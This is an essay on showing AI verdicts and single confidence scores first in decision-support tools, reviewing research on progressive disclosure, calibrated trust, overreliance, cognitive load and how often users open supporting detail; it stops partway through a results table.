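# Showing summaries first in AI decision-support tools, and what a single confidence score hides

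## What these tools show, and what they leave for a second look

A decision-support tool is software that gives a person advice, a prediction or a summary but leaves the decision to them. Doctors, caseworkers, analysts and officials use these tools. Many of the tools show a short answer at the top, often with one percentage beside it, and put the material the answer is based on a click or two away.

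A seventy-year-old woman might arrive at a hospital with a fever, a cough and shortness of breath. The doctor, who has perhaps four minutes, opens her file in a decision-support tool and sees "pneumonia, 80% confidence". One click opens a list of alternatives, with heart failure and a blood clot in the lung near the top, and a note that one blood test result is missing. Another click opens her record, with her earlier admissions, current drugs, X-ray and nurses' notes.

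The first screen is what she sees without doing anything, and the detail layer is what she has to take some action to see. The 80% is a confidence score, a single estimate of how likely the tool's answer is to be right. It is trustworthy only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 in every 100 answers marked 80% are right.

Even if it is, the first screen doesn't show whether the other 20% is spread across a dozen minor illnesses or almost all on the clot, which can kill. It also doesn't show whether the missing blood test could overturn the diagnosis. The doctor can find out most of this in two clicks, if she thinks to look.

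### Where the layout comes from

Designers call this arrangement progressive disclosure. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, in *Progressive Disclosure* (2026), defines it as a technique that first shows only the most important options and reveals the specialised ones, on a secondary display, when the user asks for them. A phone camera opens with shutter, zoom and flash, and keeps the manual settings in a "Pro" mode. The usual argument for the technique is that a crowded screen adds to cognitive load, the demand that a task and its display place on a person's limited working memory. (Engineers who build AI agents also use "progressive disclosure" for feeding instructions to a model in stages, which is a different matter.)

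The classic evidence comes from IBM in the early 1980s, when word processors were gaining functions quickly and beginners were getting lost in them. John Carroll, Caroline Carrithers and their colleagues built a "training wheels" version of a commercial word processor. They reported it in two 1984 papers, though Carroll had already described how it worked in *Presentation and Form in User Interface Architecture* (1983). The team kept the functions for creating, revising and printing a document, and blocked the seven or eight most damaging mistakes they had seen new users make in an earlier study. The menus looked the same. A beginner who chose a blocked item got a message that it was not available on the Training System, and could choose again from the same place.

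Learners on the cut-down version reached the typing screen and began real work in less than half the time that the best group on the full program needed. By the end of the experiment, they typed and printed a simple letter more than twice as fast. Nielsen reports that the full-program group lost almost a quarter of its time recovering from errors that the training version blocked.

Carroll found that the training group reduced the share of its time spent on errors by almost 50% more than the other group did. Over 90% of that improvement came from mistakes that the training version still allowed, so little of it can be explained by the errors that the version blocked. The learners had apparently understood the program better, and they also did better on a test of its concepts.

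Later work is consistent with this. In *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System*, Carroll and Carrithers found faster learning in two experiments, one with people who learned by doing and one with people who learned from a manual. *Learning a word processing system with training wheels and guided exploration* (1986) reports that people who started on the simple version later handled the full program's advanced functions better than people who trained on the full program from the start.

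This is good evidence about teaching beginners to operate software, but nobody in these experiments had to judge whether the word processor was right. The studies also don't show whether learners would move from the simple level to the full one on their own. Carroll pointed out that the one time his team watched learners switch, the experimenters had told them to. He hoped that seeing the disabled options would tempt people to try them later, but he had not tested this, and he knew that experienced users often keep to a small part of a system.

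The second ancestor is a rule for displaying data, which Shneiderman (1996) stated in *The Eyes Have It*: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand." It is a designer's rule of thumb that he had rediscovered in ten projects, and he offered it only as a starting point. The user first sees the whole collection, then narrows it to a few dozen items, then clicks on one to see its details. One of his examples, LifeLines, laid out a person's history along a timeline. Its designers also meant it for medical records, where a doctor could click on a drug to see the related visit report, prescription and laboratory test.

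### What changes when the first screen is a verdict

LifeLines and the invented pneumonia tool could draw on the same record, and both keep the details one click away. But the LifeLines overview is a small picture of the whole record, so a doctor can see roughly what is there and, with luck, notice a gap. "Pneumonia, 80% confidence" is a conclusion drawn from the record, and it doesn't show how much information it is based on or what is missing.

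The older designs also depended on users having their own reasons to look further. A typist looks for an advanced function because the page she is working on requires it, and someone browsing a map clicks on a city because it interests her. An AI tool may put the evidence a person needs to judge its answer in the detail layer, and users then lack a reason of their own to open it. The doctor would open the layer if she suspected that the answer was wrong, but the best grounds for suspecting it are inside the layer.

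Current design advice does not yet fully account for this. Nielsen says designers must never hide decision-critical information, including price, requirements, risks and privacy terms, because "a hidden alarm costs an incident". Yet he advises that AI answers give the verdict first and put the confidence caveats one tap deeper, with error bars on request. His example is a question about whether a website needs a redesign, where this advice is harmless enough. For the pneumonia patient, the two rules conflict because the missing blood test is both a caveat and a risk.

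His method for deciding what goes on each level does not settle this either. He sorts by frequency of use, and thinks people should be able to finish about 80% of their tasks without opening the second level. That works for camera settings. But a missing test changes the diagnosis in only a minority of cases, so sorting by frequency would put it on the second level, even though the doctor most needs to see it in those cases.

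Putting the entire record on the first screen would not be a good design either, because a doctor could miss the blood test there as easily as in a closed panel. Nielsen's complaint about AI systems that answer a yes-or-no question with 800 words is fair. Someone has to choose what the doctor sees first. A camera's designer can make that choice once for everybody, but the fact that matters most in a diagnosis differs from patient to patient.

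### Trust that fits the tool

The harm done by a first screen that shows too little depends on how people use it. The terms for describing that use are older than today's AI and come largely from the study of aircraft, ships and industrial plants.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the automation or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they said is commonly caused by false alarms. False alarms become more frequent when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with it. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so poor reliance on a tool is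 not always the user's fault.

The idea of calibration comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost their benefits. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short.

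A person can trust a system about the right amount on average and still trust it too much or too little in particular cases. Lee and See describe two properties of trust that help explain why. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's ability changes. When resolution is poor, a large difference in ability barely affects trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to the particular function in use and to changes in ability from one moment to the next. A doctor might be right to trust the pneumonia tool on most days, but she should trust it less tonight because a test result is missing. She can't make that adjustment from the first screen alone.

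Lee and See also sort the information people base trust on into three kinds. Performance is how reliably the system does its job, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers built it for. An "80%" shown alone describes only performance.

For single decisions, researchers now use the plainer terms overreliance, which means following wrong advice, and underreliance, which means rejecting right advice. The doctor overrelies if the tool wrongly suggests pneumonia and she treats for it when the patient has heart failure. She underrelies if the tool is right but she rejects its diagnosis in favor of her own and sends the patient home.

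Automation bias, one cause of overreliance, is the tendency to let an automated suggestion replace one's own search and judgement. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when the doctor never thinks of a clot. In a commission error, the person follows the tool although other available information contradicts it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. If that is right, telling doctors to "always check the details" does little to prevent automation bias.

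### Why researchers measure what people do

Asking people whether they trust a tool may not show whether they rely on it. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Reliance also depends on workload, time, the effort of using the system, and a person's confidence in her own skill. A tired doctor may follow a tool she has little trust in because checking takes too long.

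*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak link between how much people said they trusted an AI and how often they agreed with it. The researchers asked people recruited online to imagine working in a university's student support office, and 298 completed the study. Each participant judged whether 15 students would graduate or drop out, with predictions from a simulated AI that was wrong in four of the cases, then filled in a questionnaire about their trust. The correlation between stated trust and agreement was 0.25, so differences in stated trust account for only about 6% of the differences in agreement. People who said they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but relied on it no less than the others did.

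Counting agreement has a weakness of its own. If the doctor already thinks that the patient has pneumonia and the tool gives the same answer, her agreement shows nothing about reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people rely on AI advice when they should. About half of them score the cases in which the person's first answer and the advice differ in correctness:

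| Person's first answer | AI advice | Final answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on oneself |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

To fill in such a table, experimenters have to collect an answer before they show the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies did this at least in part. Answering first may itself change how people respond to the advice. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, about half of the participants gave an answer before seeing the prediction, while the rest saw it at once. Those who answered first accepted wrong advice significantly more often. The direction of the effect is unsettled, because this result rests on only four wrong predictions and some earlier work had found the reverse. Still, a rate of overreliance measured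 in a two-step experiment may not apply to a hospital where the advice is on the screen from the start.

The participants are a larger worry. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, mostly lay people or online crowd workers, and that seven used a simulated AI. Behavioural measures are still better than questionnaires, which cannot show whether anyone followed bad advice. But so far researchers have used them mainly on people who had little at stake and no professional knowledge to check the tool's answer against.

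## Does holding back detail reduce mental load?

The argument from cognitive load starts with working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment and has room for only a few items. A doctor treating a feverish patient has to keep in mind the symptoms, the current drugs, the earlier admissions and several possible diagnoses. Anything else that takes her attention leaves less room for them.

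Psychologists divide the load on working memory by its source. Intrinsic load comes from the task itself. For example, pneumonia and heart failure are hard to tell apart because they share symptoms, and a better screen won't change that. The display adds extraneous load when the doctor has to hunt for one result in a table of forty or decode an abbreviation. Progressive disclosure is a way to cut extraneous load. If the first screen shows only what the doctor needs for her next step, she has less to search and filter, and she can take in the next batch once she has dealt with the first.

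If holding back detail reduces mental load, it could make decisions safer as well as more comfortable. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, summarise earlier research in which people whose attention was strained often stopped looking for information too soon and gave rare events too little weight. An overloaded doctor might therefore dismiss an unlikely blood clot.

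Staging also adds mental load, because a doctor who clicks through to the record has to remember the first screen while she reads the second. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, point out that information in plain view can reduce load because people no longer have to hold several pieces of it in memory. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* describes how an explanation saves people from guessing why a machine did something, but a long one gives them more to process. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

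A lower mental load can also mean that the doctor is overlooking something she should consider. If the tool mentions the missing blood test only in the detail layer, she may find the case easier just because she isn't taking the missing test into account.

### How researchers measure load

The most common tool for measuring mental load is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After finishing a task, a person rates six things: how mentally demanding it was, how physically demanding it was, how rushed she felt, how hard she worked, how frustrated she was, and how well she thinks she did. Researchers then average the ratings, sometimes giving more weight to those she considers most important for that task.

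The questionnaire is cheap and needs no equipment, but its score covers the whole task, so it doesn't separate intrinsic load from extraneous load. Experimenters can only estimate the display's effect by giving people the same task with two displays and attributing any difference in scores to the display. Because people answer afterwards, their overall impression can leave out a few difficult seconds. A low score is also ambiguous, because the doctor might have understood the case easily or never noticed what was difficult about it.

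People can also misattribute load. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, NASA-TLX scores rose mainly because participants rated physical demand higher, although the new display had only given them more to read. Some researchers therefore add measures that don't depend on opinion, such as how long people look at each part of the display or how well they do a second task at the same time. These can also be ambiguous, since a longer look could mean either difficulty or interest.

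According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, performance tends to be best at moderate mental load and suffers at both extremes; people with too little to do become bored and less vigilant. The lowest load would therefore not be the right target, even if load could be measured perfectly.

### The emotion meter

The best-known argument for applying progressive disclosure to AI explanations comes from a study of the E-meter, a website that estimated people's moods from their writing. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure: Designing for Effective Transparency*, asked users to write at least 100 words about an emotional experience from the past week. As they typed, a gauge filled and turned green if the software rated the text positive, or emptied and turned red if it rated it negative.

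The software was a linear regression, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. Springer and Whittaker trained it on 6,249 short entries by 164 people who had also rated their own moods. It used only the 600 words that best predicted those ratings. It was not very accurate. In testing, it accounted for about a quarter of the variation in mood, and it would miss by about 16 points on average on the gauge's scale from 0 to 100.

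The researchers compared a version that showed only the gauge with one that also coloured each word according to its weight, so that users could see which words affected the reading. They recruited 100 people online and kept 74 after checking their written answers. Each of the 74 used both versions.

Before using the tool, participants watched animations of two versions, one with coloured words and one with the gauge alone, with filler Latin in place of real text. They expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate, rating it 4.57 on average, against 4.24 for the other. One wrote of feeling "more confident in knowing exactly how it comes up with its answers". After using both, participants rated them about equally for accuracy and trust. When asked which they would use again, 37 chose each version.

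The two versions had almost the same NASA-TLX scores (p = 0.95), even though mental load was the obvious explanation for the change and 13 participants complained that the colouring distracted them. Perhaps the colouring irritated people without making the task more demanding, or perhaps a questionnaire filled in afterwards missed brief interruptions. Springer and Whittaker acknowledge that a more sensitive measure, taken while people work, might have given a different result.

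The comments suggest another explanation. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge said they did because it assessed their writing as a whole, not just individual words. They were wrong, since both versions ran the same model, which assessed only individual words. The coloured version also exposed mistakes that the gauge alone would have hidden. One participant had used the word "isolated" to express their most negative thought, saw that the software had marked it as unimportant, and could not overlook the error.

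Springer and Whittaker then interviewed 12 students as they used the system. Half saw the colours while typing, and half saw them afterwards by clicking a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several wanted to see only the strongly emotional words. Others were puzzled that "I" counted as slightly negative, though earlier research had linked frequent use of the first person to depression and low mood. Four thought the colours contradicted the gauge because they assumed the gauge compared the number of positive and negative words, when one strong word such as "upset" could outweigh several mild ones. One of the four eventually worked this out.

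Based on these interviews, the researchers proposed explaining the rating in steps. The user first sees only the rating. Clicking the button shows one sentence about how the system calculated it, a second click shows the few words that mattered most, and further clicks show the remaining words and then how the researchers collected the data. For a tool that predicts a patient's risk of disease, they suggest starting with the risk score and a short explanation, then showing the factors behind it, then similar patients, and finally letting the user change the patient's details to see how the prediction changes. They left testing this design to future work.

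Springer and Whittaker's longer 2020 article covers four studies with the emotion system. They found that detail helped people form an idea of how the algorithm worked but could lower their opinion of its accuracy when it revealed errors. People consulted the detail more while they were still forming that idea. Springer and Whittaker again suggest that users may benefit from simplified feedback at first, but acknowledge that such feedback "hides potential system errors".

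### Whether hiding the errors helped

That last part is hard to accept as advice for a decision-support tool. The E-meter was a weak predictor, so a user's trust became better calibrated when they thought less of it after seeing what it had done with "isolated". It became worse calibrated when they believed that the plain gauge considered the context. Springer and Whittaker measured which version people preferred, trusted and considered accurate, and a display can do well on all three measures because it hides its mistakes.

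Full detail misled people too. Some users objected to the weight on "I", which the model had probably got right, and someone who rejects a good answer because one component looks odd is relying on the tool too little. So colouring all the words didn't solve the problem either. Users most needed to know that the meter would typically be off by 16 points, and neither version, as its designers describe it, showed them that.

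The hidden errors did little harm here because nothing important depended on the E-meter's answers and users already knew how they felt. If it rated a miserable week as cheerful, they could see that it was wrong. Springer and Whittaker chose emotion partly for this reason, and noted that ordinary users may be less able to judge an algorithm's interpretation in a field like medical diagnosis. A doctor who sees "pneumonia, 80% confidence" has no known diagnosis to compare it with.

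However, the sequence of steps doesn't require designers to put errors and gaps last. They could show a short answer with its most serious known problem and still keep the full list of weights behind a button.

### A test of staging itself

The E-meter comparison varied how much people saw, but did not test whether the same detail is easier to handle in stages, as the load argument predicts. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested this more directly with 32 participants. Their explanations described an AI system's training data, including who collected it, what it contains and its intended use. Each explanation was either a summary or a detailed account, shown with or without progressive disclosure.

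The detailed version made participants trust the system more, see it as fairer, and feel they understood it better. It also raised their cognitive load, but they still preferred it. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce the load, though it made people feel they had learned more.

A companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), reports that load stayed moderate even with the detailed explanations, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale. There may have been little overload for staging to relieve. With only 32 participants, the study could also easily have missed a small benefit. The result is a reason to doubt that staging reliably lowers load, but it doesn't rule out a benefit for a tired doctor reading a far longer record.

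A project page on one author's website, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, gives a more favourable account of the same study. It reports that detailed explanations shown in stages produced mental load comparable to that of summaries, and that users preferred the summaries. Both claims conflict with the abstract of the published paper, which is the better authority. The page also recommends showing detail in stages as the best design for critical evaluation, but the published findings on load don't support so strong a recommendation.

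Anik and Bunt are cautious about how much their participants' sense of understanding shows. They asked people to list the AI system's strengths and weaknesses and tried to score the accuracy of these critiques, but people drew different and defensible conclusions from the same information. The gain in perceived understanding could therefore include an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. Some participants also read only parts of the detailed explanation, perhaps favouring whatever fitted their first impression. The summaries sometimes left people doubtful, which would lower a summary's rating in a satisfaction survey, but doubt may be the right response when the system has disclosed very little.

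People who misunderstand a system may not feel that anything is missing, so asking them whether they need more detail doesn't solve the problem. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026), in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, make this point about their own questionnaire, which measures how transparent a technology feels and how much transparency people want. They say researchers also have to test what users know.

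### What happens when operators see more

Human-factors researchers have studied a related question for years with people who supervise drones, vehicles and power plants. They call a display transparent if it shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. In experiments, they add this information in steps and measure workload and performance. If detail were generally a burden, workload should rise as they add more.

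Mostly it doesn't. van de Merwe and colleagues searched two decades of publications and found 17 experimental studies in safety-critical fields, more than half of them military. Only two reported higher workload with more transparency. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display, and the other is the study in which physical demand went up. The remaining studies that reported workload found either no change or a reduction. The pattern varied with the operator's job:

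| Operator's job | Studies | Workload when the display showed more | Performance when the display showed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the automation's proposals | 6 | No change found | Mostly better at telling good proposals from bad; speed mixed |
| Supervise and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly lower, higher in one study | Mostly better, with one clear exception |
| Monitor only | 6 | Mixed | Rarely measured |

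The studies closest to the doctor's situation are those in which people accept or reject an automated system's proposals. In one, participants acted as air traffic controllers and judged suggestions for keeping aircraft apart. In others, they chose between plans for sending out unmanned vehicles. Several of these studies found that people relied on the automation more appropriately when they could see more of its reasoning, accepting more correct proposals and rejecting more incorrect ones.

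The exception in the table comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), which reports three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran in a nuclear power plant simulator. In the first two, licensed operators saw the automation's activity next to the components it was controlling, along with some dedicated displays and spoken messages. They reported lower workload and responded faster to problems. In the third, an automated agent ran the whole plant and its activities appeared on separate displays. Workload didn't change, but operators detected fewer process deviations and did less checking.

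van de Merwe and colleagues think the separate displays may have drawn attention away from the plant, which operators had to watch at the same time as the agent. That would count against a detail layer on a screen of its own. The third experiment also used a different kind of automation, however, so the layout may not be to blame.

Researchers in this field also cite Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, as evidence that transparency can improve people's use of automation without increasing decision time or perceived workload. Newer experiments have had similar results. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, people deciding whether to agree with advice about uninhabited vehicles were more accurate with the more transparent display, and their decision times and perceived workload also improved. Prompting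 them to slow down and check the display when their trust was inappropriate did not make them more accurate.

Experienced users also seem to cope with more detail. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 ship's navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in collision avoidance affected navigators' situation awareness and performance, but not their workload.

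The review's findings call for caution. Twelve of its 17 studies used people without expertise in the job, usually students or local residents, and sample sizes ran from 10 to 176. Many studies reported their statistics too incompletely for the reviewers to combine the results. Self-ratings were a problem here too. In one experiment, transparency improved people's scores on a test of what they knew about the situation, but not their ratings of how aware they felt. The benefit may also depend on whether the system gives advice along with the information. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), additional information improved performance only when the system also recommended a decision.

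Progressive disclosure lets each user choose how much detail to see. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that greater transparency made people more accurate, but that letting operators set the level themselves worked no better than fixing it for them. On this evidence, having the choice doesn't seem harmful, but it didn't improve accuracy. Busy people also might not open the details at all.

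### Load depends on the kind of detail

Expertise can't fully explain why more detail raised load for Anik and Bunt's participants but not for most of the operators, since most of the operator studies also used novices. The studies differed more in their material. Anik and Bunt gave people a description of a dataset to read, while the operator displays often used icons, colours and short messages about the decision at hand, such as a vehicle's remaining resources or the reason for its route. An operator judging a plan needs those facts and would otherwise have to work them out or guess.

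By that reasoning, a note that one blood test is missing, placed beside the diagnosis, should take the doctor very little effort to read and might save her some. A full list of the model's numerical weights could take a good deal of effort. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool that recommends a change of dose and justifies it with scores such as "kidney function +0.15". They argue that a clinician needs to know why the change makes sense for this patient.

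The design principles come partly from contextual interviews with six nursing staff in German home care, who were also observed during ordinary shifts, and from interviews with six AI experts. One principle is to control how much information appears at once. Interviews with twelve people can identify what they need, but can't show that a particular layout lowers mental load. The nursing staff's needs also depended on staffing and shift conditions, which screen design can't fix.

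A tool can also change how it condenses evidence without changing the amount. Quan and Chin tested this in two experiments with 54 participants each. People chose between two options by uncovering information one piece at a time until they decided they had seen enough. They could type notes to an assistant built on a language model and ask it for a summary. One version of the assistant returned the gist, meaning the overall picture and what mattered most, while another returned a verbatim summary, which kept the specific details and comparisons. A third condition offered no feedback.

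Participants with the assistant chose more accurately and felt more confident, especially when useful information appeared unpredictably. Gist summaries were associated with more efficient use of the evidence. They may also have discouraged people from searching longer than necessary, although the authors report that pattern only descriptively. Verbatim summaries led people to explore more. Neither format is better for every purpose. A doctor with a clear-cut case might do well with the gist, while one who has settled on pneumonia too early might benefit from details that keep her looking.

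These results support summaries of material the reader already knows. The participants had written the notes that the assistant condensed and had already seen the evidence the notes described, so they could notice if the summary left something out. The doctor reads "pneumonia, 80% confidence" before she has opened the record, so she doesn't yet know enough to notice what is missing.

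## Do people open the details, and does it help?

Whether the doctor opens the record depends on what she expects to find there. She has perhaps four minutes, and reading the record could take all of them. If "pneumonia" is right, she will have used that time to confirm what the first screen showed.

### When a check is worth the time

Her choice is a bet with her own time, and it involves four quantities:

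- *q*, the chance, as she sees it, that the advice is wrong
- *d*, the chance that a check reveals the error, if there is one
- *L*, the cost of acting on the error
- *c*, the cost of checking

On average, a check is worth making if *q* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*.

Suppose that a check reveals half of all errors, that an error costs an hour of extra work, and that checking takes four minutes. If the doctor thinks the tool is wrong one time in five, a check saves her 0.20 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes on average, so she makes it. If she thinks the tool is wrong one time in twenty, it saves only 1.5 minutes, and she skips it. The answer also changes with the other quantities:

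| Believed chance of error (*q*) | Chance that a check reveals it (*d*) | Cost of the error (*L*) | Average saving | Cost of checking (*c*) | Open the details? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 60 min | 6 min | 4 min | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 60 min | 1.5 min | 4 min | No |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 60 min | 1.5 min | 1 min | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.1 | 60 min | 1.2 min | 4 min | No |

The first screen affects this decision because the doctor gets her idea of *q* from it. Suppose the tool shows 95% for answers that are right only 80% of the time, and she takes the score at face value and skips the check. Over 100 such cases, she saves 400 minutes of checking but loses 600 minutes to 10 errors that the checks would have caught. She is also unlikely to find out that the score is inflated, because she skips the checks that would have shown her. She can more easily discover that a score is too low, since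 it leads her to check answers that keep turning out to be right.

The sum uses minutes, which are a poor measure of the harm from a missed blood clot. If *L* includes a death, almost any check is worth making. The sum also leaves out that the doctor spends her own time on the check, while the patient suffers most of the harm from an error. A caseworker with forty files to clear is in the same position, and may check less than the people in those files would want.

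Opening the details can also do harm. Some users of the E-meter, the website that rated moods, objected to a word weight that was probably right. Suppose seeing the details leads the doctor to reject one in twenty correct answers, and she also loses an hour to each of those mistakes. At *q* = 0.20, she loses an average of 0.80 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.4 minutes per check. The average benefit falls from 6 minutes to 3.6, so a four-minute check is no longer worth making.

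### Testing the bargain with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit, largely without noticing. They were responding to the more pessimistic view that people accept wrong advice because of biases they can do little about. As a counterexample, they point out that few people would answer an important email from their boss with a suggested auto-reply.

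Five experiments tested the idea with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

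In small mazes, the highlighted route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. These mazes were easy to solve, so the route saved little effort. It made no clear difference in medium-sized mazes either, although the researchers had expected it to. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), tracing a route was much faster than finding one, and people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

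Other participants got the same route in words ("left, up, right"), which made it tedious to follow. They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who had no explanation.

People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their reward for an explanation. They gave up about 19 credits (about two cents) more for a highlighted route than for a written explanation.

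These results support the roles of *c* and *L*. They provide little evidence about *q*, because the researchers tried to hold trust constant by giving no accuracy figure and, after the training rounds, no feedback. The route was also on the screen from the start, so the effort was in following it. In a layered display, people have to decide whether to click before they know how hard the details will be to read.

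### How often people click

*Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) recorded clicks in an experiment with 810 volunteers. Each volunteer judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths, imagining that the true ones would go into a pamphlet for a children's health organisation. One click revealed ChatGPT's answer, and a second revealed its explanation. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong, and it was wrong about four of the ten statements.

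On average, volunteers opened the AI's answer for 30% of the statements and its explanation for 23%, so when they opened an answer, they usually opened the explanation too. About a third never opened an explanation. Those who did gave their final answer an average of 14 seconds after opening it.

The doctor doesn't face this choice, because her tool shows its answer automatically. The 30% measures how often people wanted advice. The second click is more like opening a detail layer, but only people who had already chosen to consult the AI could make it, and they may have been unusually interested in its output.

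Opening the AI's answer went along with better judgements when it was right and much worse ones when it was wrong:

| | Accuracy of people who opened the AI's answer | Accuracy of people who did not |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90% | 84% |
| AI wrong | 23% | 57% |

The volunteers chose when to ask, so the AI's answer may not explain the whole gap. They probably asked more often about statements they were unsure of, and would have got more of those wrong anyway. Still, given the 23%, having an explanation one click away seems not to have protected many of them.

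Mei and colleagues mainly wanted to know which people ask for the AI's help. Volunteers completed a questionnaire that measured "buckpassing", a tendency to leave decisions to other people. Those who scored high on it opened the AI's answers for 33% of statements, compared with 25% for low scorers. High scorers also spent less time on the explanations, while people who described themselves as careful decision-makers spent more. These differences were small. Each extra point on a 12-point scale changed reading time by about half a second, and the link between buckpassing and opening the AI's answer was only marginally significant after the researchers controlled for age, education and similar factors.

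Uncertainty about one's own answer also seems to matter. *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cau and Spano, 2025) found that users who requested help were less confident. Cau and Spano suggest that seeking help may undermine people's confidence, but it is just as plausible that people ask because they are already unsure, as the cost-benefit rule would predict. People who scored higher on one measure of curiosity asked for help less often, contrary to a common assumption.

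Cau and Spano offered four types of explanation on request: how the model reached a particular prediction, general statistics about its training data, how the model behaved both in the individual case and overall, and a mix of data and model information. They found no significant differences among the four in accuracy or overreliance. Changing which description of the model and its data appears in the detail layer may therefore not help much.

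### A case in which most people looked

People opened far more details in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking experiment with 208 participants recruited online. Each participant judged eight claims, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw a language model's verdict with a certainty percentage, and could open the documents behind the verdict from two boxes on the same screen. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or call for more research.

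Of these participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which AI answers came with links to outside sources, and people clicked only 10–28% of the time, or about 7% for health questions. The health figure doesn't fit the cost-benefit rule well, since people should check more when their health is involved, but participants in an experiment may not have felt that anything was at stake.

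A likely reason for the difference is that the documents were easy to check. They opened in place, so nobody had to leave the page or search an unfamiliar website for the relevant passage. But the researchers did not compare the two layouts directly, and other features of the task also encouraged people to look. Participants were paid to assess the AI, had minutes to spend on each claim, and had nothing else to do, whereas the doctor has other patients waiting.

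One part of the experiment showed that putting an explanation between the answer and the evidence can lead people to check less of the evidence. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the verdict with either a written explanation or only a restatement of the verdict and its certainty. Of those without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% of those given an explanation of the model's uncertainty and 57% of those given an explanation of its verdict.

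Trust seems to affect this kind of click as the rule predicts. People who trusted the fact-checking system less reported using the documents more often, and one wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlation was modest (−0.29), and because participants rated their trust at the end, some may have lost trust by reading the documents. In the food experiment, by contrast, people who thought that conversational AI was usually right were more likely to open its answers. An organisation that counts clicks in its own software therefore needs to know whether people are clicking to get advice, which they do out of trust, or to inspect the evidence, which they may do out of doubt.

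### Making people think first

If people skip checks they ought to make, designers can try to interrupt them. Medicine has long used such interruptions, including checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, and a requirement to rule out one alternative. Researchers call them cognitive forcing functions. They come at the moment of decision and are meant to make people reason through a case rather than go with their first impression.

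Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on AI-supported decisions. They analysed answers from 199 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove three times out of four.

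Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. In the forcing versions, they had to wait 30 seconds, give their own answer first, or click a button to see the suggestion. Others had no AI at all. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with forcing |
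|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

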